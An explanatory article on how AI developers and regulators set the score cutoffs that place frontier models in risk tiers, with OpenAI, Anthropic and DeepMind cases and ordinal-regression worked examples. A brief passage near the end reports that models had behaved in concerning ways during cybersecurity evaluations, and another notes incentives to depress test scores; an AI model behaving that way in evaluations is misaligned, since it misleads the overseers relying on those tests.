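# Setting the cutoffs that turn AI capability scores into risk levels: fitted to data or set by policy

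## Scores, risk levels and the cutoffs between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations on them before release. These check whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. The result is usually a number, but the companies' safety frameworks use a few ordered risk levels, each with its own required safeguards. Converting scores into levels requires cutoffs, the scores at which one level ends and the next begins. A developer can compute the cutoffs from past cases whose correct level is already known, or a developer, regulator or expert panel can choose them on other grounds.

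### A model at the boundary

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes fifteen simulated attacks on computer networks. The model had sixteen attempts at each attack and passed if at least one succeeded. It passed twelve of the fifteen, or 80%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, the new model succeeded 90% of the time and the old one 87%. The two models tied on a set of professional hacking puzzles.

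OpenAI then had to decide whether these results put the model at the High level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors conversations for signs of attack planning, records strikes against each account, and makes frequent users of the riskier functions verify their identity.

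According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company's leadership and its internal Safety Advisory Group judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for High. Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there. The model had passed the "canary thresholds", the pass marks on all three tests, and OpenAI could not rule High out. Irregular, a security lab that tested the model independently, describes the High rating in its *Model Evaluation* as a conservative approach to deployment, and notes that the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

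(OpenAI has since begun to revise these levels: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite in August 2026.)

### Score, tier, cutoff and labelled case

The 80% in this example is a score, the continuous number a model gets from one evaluation or several combined. High is a tier, one of a few ordered risk levels with required safeguards attached. A cutoff is the score at which a model passes from one tier to the next. OpenAI's cyber scale also has a Critical tier above High. If everything below High counts as a tier, the scale has three tiers and two cutoffs. In general, K tiers need K−1 cutoffs.

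A labelled case is a model with a known score whose tier someone has established without relying on that score. GPT-5.3-Codex is a poor labelled case for cybersecurity because OpenAI placed it in High based on the same test results that a cutoff would have to sort. If investigators had instead watched it break into a well-defended network, the label would add information that the scores did not contain.

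### Three things that people call a threshold

A risk threshold is a limit on tolerated harm, stated as a probability, a severity or both. Older industries have many of them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They also cite the UK nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

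A capability threshold describes in words the ability that places a model in a tier. OpenAI's threshold for High in cybersecurity describes a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The model might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The description doesn't include a probability of harm or a test score.

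A cutoff is a number on the scale of a particular test. For example, in the same system card, OpenAI uses 36.4% as an indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, a biology test with questions about errors in laboratory protocols. That figure was the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with PhDs. For the three cyber tests, OpenAI reports that the model passed the thresholds but does not say what they were.

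Even official documents mix up the terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what were really capability thresholds. This confusion hides the gaps between score and capability and between capability and risk. A model can reach the cutoff score without having the capability. OpenAI calls excellent results on all three cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because nobody defends the simulated networks during the attack. Even when a model has the capability, the risk can stay tolerable, since harm also depends on how many attackers there are, what they want, and how well society has prepared.

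The main reason not to work with risk directly is that nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, attributes this to the lack of historical data and the potential for unprecedented kinds of failure, and finds that capability thresholds have become the most common type in safety frameworks. When a threshold is defined in words, two evaluators could easily differer over what counts as, for example, "reasonably hardened". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Evaluators given a score and a cutoff cannot differ, but they have to trust that the test is a good proxy for what the words describe.

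### The labelling rule

The arithmetic for turning scores into tiers comes from ordinal regression, the branch of statistics that predicts ordered categories such as film ratings. Its threshold methods reduce each case to a single number and cut the number line into ordered classes. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2024), in *Parallel Algorithm for Optimal Threshold Labeling of Ordinal Regression Methods*, write the rule as

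$$h(u; t) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbb{1}(u \ge t_k)$$

where u is the score, t is the list of cutoffs t₁ to t_{K−1}, and the symbol after the sum equals 1 when the score reaches the cutoff t_k and 0 when it falls short. In words: start at 1 and add one for every cutoff that the score reaches.

Suppose there are three tiers, with cutoffs at 40 and 70. A model that scores 25 reaches neither cutoff, so it is in tier 1. A model that scores 55 reaches only the first, so its tier is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that scores exactly 70 is in tier 3, because a score equal to a cutoff counts as reaching it. A model that scores 69.9 is in tier 2.

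*Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (2024) describes this method as the simplest labelling function, since it draws at most K−1 boundaries for K tiers. The method also guarantees that a higher score never leads to a lower tier. OpenAI's cyber tests fit it too, even though a model has to pass three of them. The score can be the model's weakest result, measured as its distance above or below the pass mark on that test. The model passes all three tests exactly when this score is zero or more, so the decision still uses one score and one cutoff.

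In a statistical threshold method, the computer normally learns the score as well as the cutoffs, adjusting the score until cases in higher classes tend to get higher numbers. Yamasaki and Tanaka, for instance, estimate people's ages from tens of thousands of photographs. An AI capability score comes from the design of a test, and nobody has tuned it against known tiers. The same labelling rule still applies to such a score, but without the assurance that the score puts models in the right order.

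### Task loss and empirical risk

Comparing sets of cutoffs requires a way to measure their mistakes. The task loss, written ℓ(k, l), is the penalty for assigning tier k when tier l is correct. Yamasaki and Tanaka list some popular choices. The zero-one loss is 1 for any mistake. The absolute loss is the number of tiers by which the assignment is off, and the squared loss is the square of that number. If a model belongs in tier 3 but is placed in tier 1, the penalties are 1, 2 and 4. Each of these losses penalizes under-classification (placing a model in a lower tier than it belongs in) as much as over-classification by the same number of tiers.

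The empirical risk is the average task loss over the labelled cases. "Risk" is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with danger. For n labelled cases with scores u₁ to u_n and correct tiers y₁ to y_n, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(u_i; t),\, y_i\big)$$

Suppose five models score 30, 45, 60, 65 and 80, and belong in tiers 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Cutoffs at 40 and 70 put them in tiers 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The second model is one tier too high and the fourth is one tier too low, so the empirical risk under the absolute loss is 2/5, or 0.4. Cutoffs at 50 and 62 put every model in the correct tier, which reduces the empirical risk to zero. Cutoffs at 46 and 65 do the same, so these five cases give no reason to prefer either pair.

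A fitted cutoff is one computed by minimising this average. A policy-set cutoff is one that a developer, regulator or panel has chosen on other grounds, stated or not.

### Why have tiers at all?

A developer could in principle do without tiers and tighten safeguards gradually as scores rise. One obstacle is that many safeguards are all-or-nothing or depend on other safeguards. A company either has an identity check for risky functions or does not, and monitoring is of little use without people to review what it flags. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups its measures by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. This only partly supports using tiers, because some measures can be adjusted by degrees. Within the High tier, OpenAI already adjusts each user's access based on their behaviour.

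Predictability is probably the stronger reason. Safeguards against biological or advanced cyber threats can take considerable time and money to build, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that setting thresholds in advance lets developers and regulators prepare before a hazard appears. It adds that without them, decisions become more ad hoc and accountability suffers. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to conclude that its risk is acceptable, and that a risk threshold fixed beforehand makes this harder. They concede that the company may then have an incentive to lower its risk estimate instead. Companies may likewise have an incentive to produce lower test scores.

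Tiers also allow fast action. One evening in August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model named Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation and monitoring, and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first at that level.

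Grouping scores into risk levels loses information about how models differ. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that success on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, yet both models were below High. The High tier later included GPT-5.3-Codex, then the general-purpose model described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and eventually GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could not tell from the tier alone which of these was the most dangerous.

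At the cutoff, by contrast, a small difference in score can change the risk level. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102. In December OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached its threshold on this test, and in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had. If the threshold was a fixed success rate, it lay somewhere in that gap. GPT-5.3-Codex was also much better at the network attacks, so its High rating did not depend on those three runs, but it would have if the models had differed only on CVE-Bench. A developer can make the jump between levels less abrupt by building safeguards early, and OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

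Medical statisticians have argued about this for longer. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, reject the idea that risk groups are generally more useful than a continuous estimate. If a model gives a woman a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 in every 100 women with that prediction will have a malignant tumour. A threshold just above 30% would label her "low-risk", the same as a woman whose risk is close to zero. A doctor who knew the figure might well treat the two women differently, and patients who knew it could apply their own thresholds. They think grouping does the most damage when the predictions separate the sick from the healthy poorly. They accept groups when there is little time to deliberate, as in emergency medicine.

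The medical objection to throwing information away also applies to AI, and developers can partly address it by publishing scores alongside tiers, as OpenAI does for several of its tests. The proposed replacement applies less well. It assumes a calibrated risk, meaning that predicted and observed frequencies agree, which statisticians can check against patients whose outcomes they know. A pass rate of 80% on simulated attacks does not mean an 80% chance of any outcome outside the simulation. AI also has no real counterpart to the patient who sets her own threshold, because people harmed by a cyberattack mostly had no say in the model's release.

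Placing the cutoffs means deciding which score to use, how many tiers to have, which labelled cases to trust, and which task loss to apply. These decisions depend on how much harm is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues see normative trade-offs in that question over how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of these. Which of these choices can data settle, and which are value judgements that somebody has to make and defend?

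## How developers and regulators set cutoffs by policy

For now, developers mostly set these cutoffs themselves. They begin with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI system to cause harm and how. They use it to derive a capability threshold, then choose relevant evaluations and decide which results would count as reaching the threshold. That last decision determines the model's tier, and it often isn't based on a published number.

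### From threat model to tier

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives the example of AI agents that attack large corporate networks without human help. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to this threat. If it also has basic skill in exploiting vulnerabilities and moving from one machine to the next, the risk rises sharply. The threat model therefore determines which abilities are worth testing and what level of each is too high.

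*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. It lists capability thresholds first among the elements the policies share, but the companies arrange their tiers around these thresholds differently.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, bases its risk levels on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model could amplify existing routes to such harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. The definitions give no probability of harm, so nobody can use them to calculate how capable a model must be to reach either level.

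Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. The company sets an alert threshold on its tests below each level, which a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent models in 2025 and found some in the yellow zone and none in the red.

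Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company documents, reports that under version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

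EU rules set the form of risk tiers but let companies decide their content. A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached, though they can use other criteria for risks that tiers do not suit. Requiring an unreached tier is useful because it forces a company to describe the next danger before it has a model that poses it. But a company can meet all three requirements with a badly placed cutoff. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on risk tiers, and warned that it did not believe the document would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

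California's SB-53 law similarly requires large developers to publish a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The state therefore enforces rules that each company writes for itself. It remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague threshold presumably makes a violation harder to prove.

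### The published numbers

OpenAI at least states the basis for its TroubleshootingBench cutoff, the 80th percentile of twelve human experts' scores. But that is roughly the third-best score, so a different twelve experts could easily have produced a different cutoff. The percentile is also a choice, and using the median would have lowered the cutoff.

A human baseline is appealing because people who have never seen the test can understand "better than most experts." But it doesn't link the score to harm. That would require showing that a person who reaches the cutoff could make a weapon or talk a novice through making one, and the ranking of twelve scientists contains no information about that.

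Other models can also serve as the baseline. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. A company using it can consider a model safe, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if the model meets conditions such as trailing the general capabilities of the frontier in early 2024 (METR's example date). The model must also score substantially below both the leading models of that time and human experts on a set of cheap benchmarks. This is presumably because people used those leading models widely and no catastrophe followed. That is decent evidence that models below the cutoff are safe, but it doesn't show how far above the cutoff the danger starts.

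The baseline against which developers measure risk has to stay fixed. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. If each company accepts whatever risk its rivals' models already pose, every release raises the level of risk accepted for the next one.

OpenAI also gives no reasons for the unpublished pass marks on its cyber tests, so an outsider cannot tell why a model just above the CVE-Bench mark should cause more concern than one just below it.

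None of these numbers comes from labelled cases, and none, including OpenAI's, determines a risk tier by itself. A model that crosses METR's line gets more thorough evaluations, and one that reaches a Google DeepMind alert threshold gets a closer look. The exact number therefore matters somewhat less, since a cutoff that is a little too low only leads to an unnecessary review. Setting it too high is worse, because a review that is needed never happens.

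### Reading a capability level off a curve

Irregular has published a procedure for turning many test results into one capability level. Evaluators sort their tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, and work out the success rate at each difficulty. Plotted against difficulty, the success rate usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The evaluators then pick a success rate in advance, for example 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. If s(d) is the success rate at difficulty d and p is the preset rate, the capability level is

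$$L(p) = \max\{d : s(d) \ge p\}$$

with a line drawn between neighbouring points where the crossing falls between two difficulties.

Irregular suggests 10% only as an example, and leaves each evaluator to decide how much success counts as a reasonable ability to solve the tasks. That decision can change the outcome a lot. Take two invented models, with these success rates at six levels of difficulty:

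| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 90% | 62% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| Model B | 100% | 98% | 90% | 60% | 4% | 0% |

At a preset rate of 50%, model A has a capability level of 3.4 and model B has a level of 4.2. At 10%, A has 5.2 and B has 4.9. So the preset rate affects which model counts as more capable and whether either reaches a cutoff. Only A would reach a cutoff of 5 at the 10% rate, and neither model would at the 50% rate.

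Facts about the threat can help in choosing the rate. If an attacker can retry undetected, even a low success rate is dangerous, since at 10% per attempt, sixteen independent attempts succeed at least once about 81% of the time. (Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks some knowledge will tend to fail in the same way each time.) If the first failure alerts the defenders, the overall chance of success stays closer to 10%. But someone still has to decide how likely a successful attack must be to justify the safeguards, which is a policy choice even if the rest of the procedure is arithmetic.

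The capability level then has to meet the threat model. Irregular points out that attackers can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each needing its own combination of abilities. A model poses the threat if it meets all the minimum requirements of at least one combination. This still reduces to one score and one cutoff, as with OpenAI's three cyber tests. Write L_c for the model's level on ability c and r_{j,c} for the level that route j requires. The score is then

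$$\max_j \min_{c \in j} \,(L_c - r_{j,c})$$

A route's score is the model's result on the ability where it does worst relative to the requirement, and the overall score is the highest route score. The model poses the threat when the overall score is zero or more. Adding a route can raise the overall score but never lower it, so analysts who overlook a route will tend to rate models too low. Irregular doesn't say how to set the required levels, and describes the mapping from capability measurements to risk thresholds as future work.

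### How Anthropic placed its 2026 models

Anthropic relied much less on arithmetic in its 2026 decisions on chemical and biological weapons. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it evaluated under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the evaluation, the new version puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The summary lists the CB-1 threshold as likely crossed, because the model could provide "specific, actionable information" useful even to experts. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but this required judgement calls because the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests.

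In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In their system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company judged that the models had CB-1 capabilities but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic relied on that decision in July, when it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and therefore applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. These were AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of security and deployment measures under which Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and used the same chemical and biological protections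 as for Opus 5.

Comparing a new model with an old one is a sensible way to save work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 had likewise concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. But any uncertainty about the old model's risk level carries over to the new one. Anthropic had been least sure about Mythos 5, and if that model really belonged in CB-2, showing that Opus 5 is no more dangerous would not show that Opus 5 belongs below CB-2.

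For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic ran automated tests and evaluations with human testers, and again found that the model fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, concludes that this finding depends mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. Experts and non-experts took part, and the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which first appeared in May with Opus 4.8.

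The finding that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 therefore rested mainly on people's opinions of its advice. CB-2 is about replacing world-class specialists, and an expert who has worked with the model on a realistic problem can judge that better than anyone looking at a quiz score. But a different group of experts might disagree, and outsiders cannot rerun the exercise to check. The exercise is also slow, which matters when a company releases several models in a few months.

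Developers who set risk levels by judgement can consider evidence that benchmark scores don't include. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### How well the frameworks explain their thresholds

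Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

In their ideal framework, the company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then picks a measurable indicator of risk, such as a test score, and a measurable indicator of how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching one. For example, a company might commit that if a model completes half of the network attacks in a test, its filters must stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. Risk modelling has to show that, with this pair of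 thresholds, the remaining risk stays within the stated limit.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, whether numerical or verbal. Even a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. One explanation the assessors offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods that are still being developed.

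The assessors based these percentages on what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality. They acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the work that proposed the benchmark. A company could reasonably defend the missing probabilities by saying that no one yet knows how to do the risk modelling that would earn full marks, but that doesn't excuse the undefined words.

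Stelling and colleagues want companies to set thresholds that they can justify with risk modelling. Even under this demanding standard, companies would set cutoffs by policy and show their reasons, but would not have to fit the cutoffs to labelled cases.

### The case for setting cutoffs by policy

The best argument for setting cutoffs by policy is that it can be done before the first disaster, while fitting them would require data that nobody should want to collect. A fitted cutoff for CB-2 would require some models that belong in CB-2 and some that do not, and Anthropic has not yet placed any model in CB-2. The aviation and nuclear power industries improved their safety rules gradually by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that this approach may not work for AI, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global, and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards.

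This argument applies fully to novel biological weapons but is weaker for harms that can occur on a small scale. For example, AI models have already been involved in cyber incidents, and investigators can study what those models were able to do.

Stating a risk limit in advance also lets outsiders hold a company to it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without an explicit tolerance still defines acceptable risk through the safeguards it chooses, but others cannot easily examine that definition. If the limit is explicit, people can see when a later version is weaker. One developer's detailed threshold also makes it harder for others to claim that setting one is impractical.

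Both benefits depend on the company stating its limit clearly. The public can check very little if the cutoff is secret or leaves the decision to the company's discretion. Most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

### Who should choose?

The other common objection is that developers judge their own models. A company that rates its model High has to pay for the safeguards and may lose time to competitors, which gives it an incentive to choose a lower rating. Internal checks on this incentive look weak. In the SaferAI assessment, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

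By late 2026, many people wanted governments to set at least some of the cutoffs. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked US Senate leaders to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. In November, experts convened by California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Some developers agreed in part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included mandatory safety thresholds in his outline for legislation (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

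*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, is the most specific about hazard levels. Federal agencies for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would jointly define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards match its risk.

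The proposal is modelled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The basic design carries over to AI, with a public body defining the levels and a higher level automatically bringing stricter controls. The measurement carries over much less well, because the department can categorise a nuclear facility largely by the amount of radioactive material it holds, and AI has no equivalent quantity. The agencies would have six months to deal with the same gap between test scores and danger that the companies face now.

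Government control does not guarantee better reasons for a cutoff either. In an August blueprint for federal law, ARI complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Government decisions of this kind remove the company's conflict of interest but leave the public knowing even less about where the cutoff is. As a compromise, ARI proposes that developers keep writing their frameworks and that the federal government hold them to minimum standards.

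*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were among Congress's options by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluations regime, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. A regulator with that power would need to set its own cutoffs or decide case by case, as the administration already does.

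The unsigned proposal would require the agencies to test their hazard levels against real incidents, which would improve on current practice whoever ends up in charge. If a model that broke into outside systems had been assigned a low cyber level, that level would clearly be wrong, and the agencies could justify moving the cutoff without relying on anyone's opinion of the test.

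## How cutoffs are fitted with ordinal regression

Moving a cutoff because one incident proved it wrong is a way of fitting it to a single case. Ordinal regression fits cutoffs to many labelled cases at once.

Threshold methods first learn a score and then place the cutoffs on it. A developer whose test already produces a score only needs to place the cutoffs. Learning a score is useful when someone has to decide how much each of several tests should count.

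### Learning the score

Take a developer with three cyber tests. Instead of requiring a pass on all three, as OpenAI does, it could add up the results with weights:

$$a = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

Here x₁ to x₃ are the test results and a is the learned score. A computer starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step, which requires a measure of how well the current weights fit the labels.

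The classic measure comes from ordinal logistic regression, which the statistician Peter McCullagh proposed in 1980. It gives a probability for each tier instead of naming one outright. As Yamasaki and Tanaka write the model, the probabilities depend on the score a and on K−1 boundary values b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_{K−1}:

$$P(y=k) = \begin{cases} \sigma(b_1 - a) & \text{if } k = 1 \\ \sigma(b_k - a) - \sigma(b_{k-1} - a) & \text{if } 1 < k < K \\ 1 - \sigma(b_{K-1} - a) & \text{if } k = K \end{cases} \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

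The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half at zero. The probability that the model belongs in tier k or lower is σ(b_k − a). It is above one half when the score a is below the cutoff b_k, and it shrinks as the score rises.

Suppose there are three tiers, a is a test score divided by ten, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 7. A model that scores 55 then has an 18% chance of belonging in tier 1, 64% in tier 2 and 18% in tier 3. For a model that scores 42, the chances are 45%, 49% and 6%. Cutoffs at 40 and 70 would put both models in tier 2, but the model at 42 is almost as likely to belong in tier 1. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the weights and boundaries that make the observed tiers as probable as possible.

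Other methods drop the probabilities and penalise scores that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. They can't use the task loss itself as the penalty, because it changes only in jumps. A slight change in one weight usually leaves every model in the same tier, so the average loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight. The usual solution is a surrogate loss, which replaces the task loss with one that changes gradually with the score. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, describe many ordinal methods as minimising surrogates of the zero-one, absolute or squared loss.

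A common building block is the hinge penalty, φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), where z is how far the score is on the correct side of a boundary. The penalty is zero when z is at least 1 and grows linearly as z decreases below 1.

The immediate-threshold loss adds up the penalties at the two boundaries of the correct tier y:

$$\varphi(a - b_{y-1}) + \varphi(b_y - a)$$

The all-threshold loss adds up the penalties at every boundary, whether or not it touches the correct tier:

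$$\sum_{k=1}^{y-1} \varphi(a - b_k) + \sum_{k=y}^{K-1} \varphi(b_k - a)$$

The lowest tier has no lower boundary and the highest has no upper one, so those terms drop out. Suppose a model belongs in tier 1 but its learned score is 8, above both b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 7. The immediate-threshold loss counts only the failure at b₁, which gives a penalty of 5. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty of 2 for the failure at b₂, for a total of 7. If the learned score were 5.5, both losses would be 2.5, because the score would be far enough below b₂ to incur no penalty there.

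The immediate-threshold loss is therefore a surrogate for the zero-one loss, which treats all wrong tiers equally, and the all-threshold loss is a surrogate for the absolute loss, which increases with the number of tiers the assignment is off. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game* (2026) uses both to predict the difficulty level of monsters in role-playing games.

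The choice also affects whether the boundaries stay in order. Chu and Keerthi (2005), in *New Approaches to Support Vector Ordinal Regression*, examined an earlier method that placed each boundary using only cases from the two tiers next to it. This could sometimes put b₂ below b₁. Their first remedy keeps the neighbouring-tier penalties and adds a constraint that forces the boundaries into order. Their second counts errors from all tiers at every boundary. They proved that the boundaries then come out in order without a constraint, or can be chosen to be in order if several positions are equally good. *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* proves a similar result for many popular all-threshold losses.

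Counting errors from all tiers also makes it possible to penalise some mistakes more than others. In Chu and Keerthi's example, rating an A film as C might deserve a much larger penalty than rating a B film as C. An AI developer could similarly set a larger penalty for rating a model's risk too low than for rating it too high.

### Choosing cutoffs for a finished score

The boundaries b₁ to b_{K−1} seem like natural cutoffs for the learned score, and many methods use them that way. Another option is to use the logistic model's tier probabilities to assign the tier with the lowest expected task loss.

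Under the absolute loss, the two approaches give the same cutoffs, because the tier with the lowest expected loss is the median one, and the median moves up a tier exactly where the score passes a boundary. Under the zero-one loss, the best choice is the most probable tier, and the cutoffs shift. In the example with boundaries at 4 and 7, the lower cutoff moves from a test score of 40 to about 41. If the boundaries were less than about 1.39 apart, or 14 points on the test, tier 2 would never be the most probable, so no model would be assigned to it, and a company that chose the zero-one loss because it seemed neutral might not notice.

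Yamasaki (2023) proved in *Optimal Threshold Labeling for Ordinal Regression Methods* that choosing tiers by probability also amounts to using cutoffs in typical applications, and that all these conventional cutoffs can be worse than necessary. The cutoffs minimise a surrogate loss, which depends on each score's distance from the cutoff as well as which side it is on. They need not minimise the task loss that the user cares about.

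His alternative, optimal threshold labelling, leaves the learned score unchanged and picks the cutoffs that minimise the average loss on the data, using the loss function the user has chosen for the task.

When Yamasaki switched existing methods to these cutoffs, classification improved in many of the experiments on real-world datasets, but not all. The new cutoffs can't do worse than the old ones on the cases used for fitting, but they can do worse on new cases, which are the ones that matter to a company about to release a model.

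Fitting cutoffs is easier to apply to AI than learning a score, because it requires only a list of scores, the correct tier for each and a task loss. If the scores rank the models badly, fitting still finds the best available cutoffs, but their empirical risk will be high.

### Twelve models

The following invented example has three tiers and uses the absolute loss. Twelve models have these scores, with the correct tier in brackets: 10 (1), 18 (1), 25 (1), 33 (1), 38 (2), 42 (1), 50 (2), 57 (2), 63 (2), 70 (3), 74 (2) and 85 (3).

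No pair of cutoffs can sort the models perfectly, because the model that scored 38 belongs in a higher tier than the one that scored 42, and the model that scored 70 belongs in a higher tier than the one that scored 74.

Moving a cutoff changes a model's risk level only when the cutoff passes that model's score, so it is enough to try the eleven midpoints between neighbouring scores, one value below all the scores and one above them. That gives thirteen candidates for each cutoff and 91 pairs in which the lower cutoff does not exceed the upper one, few enough for a computer to try them all.

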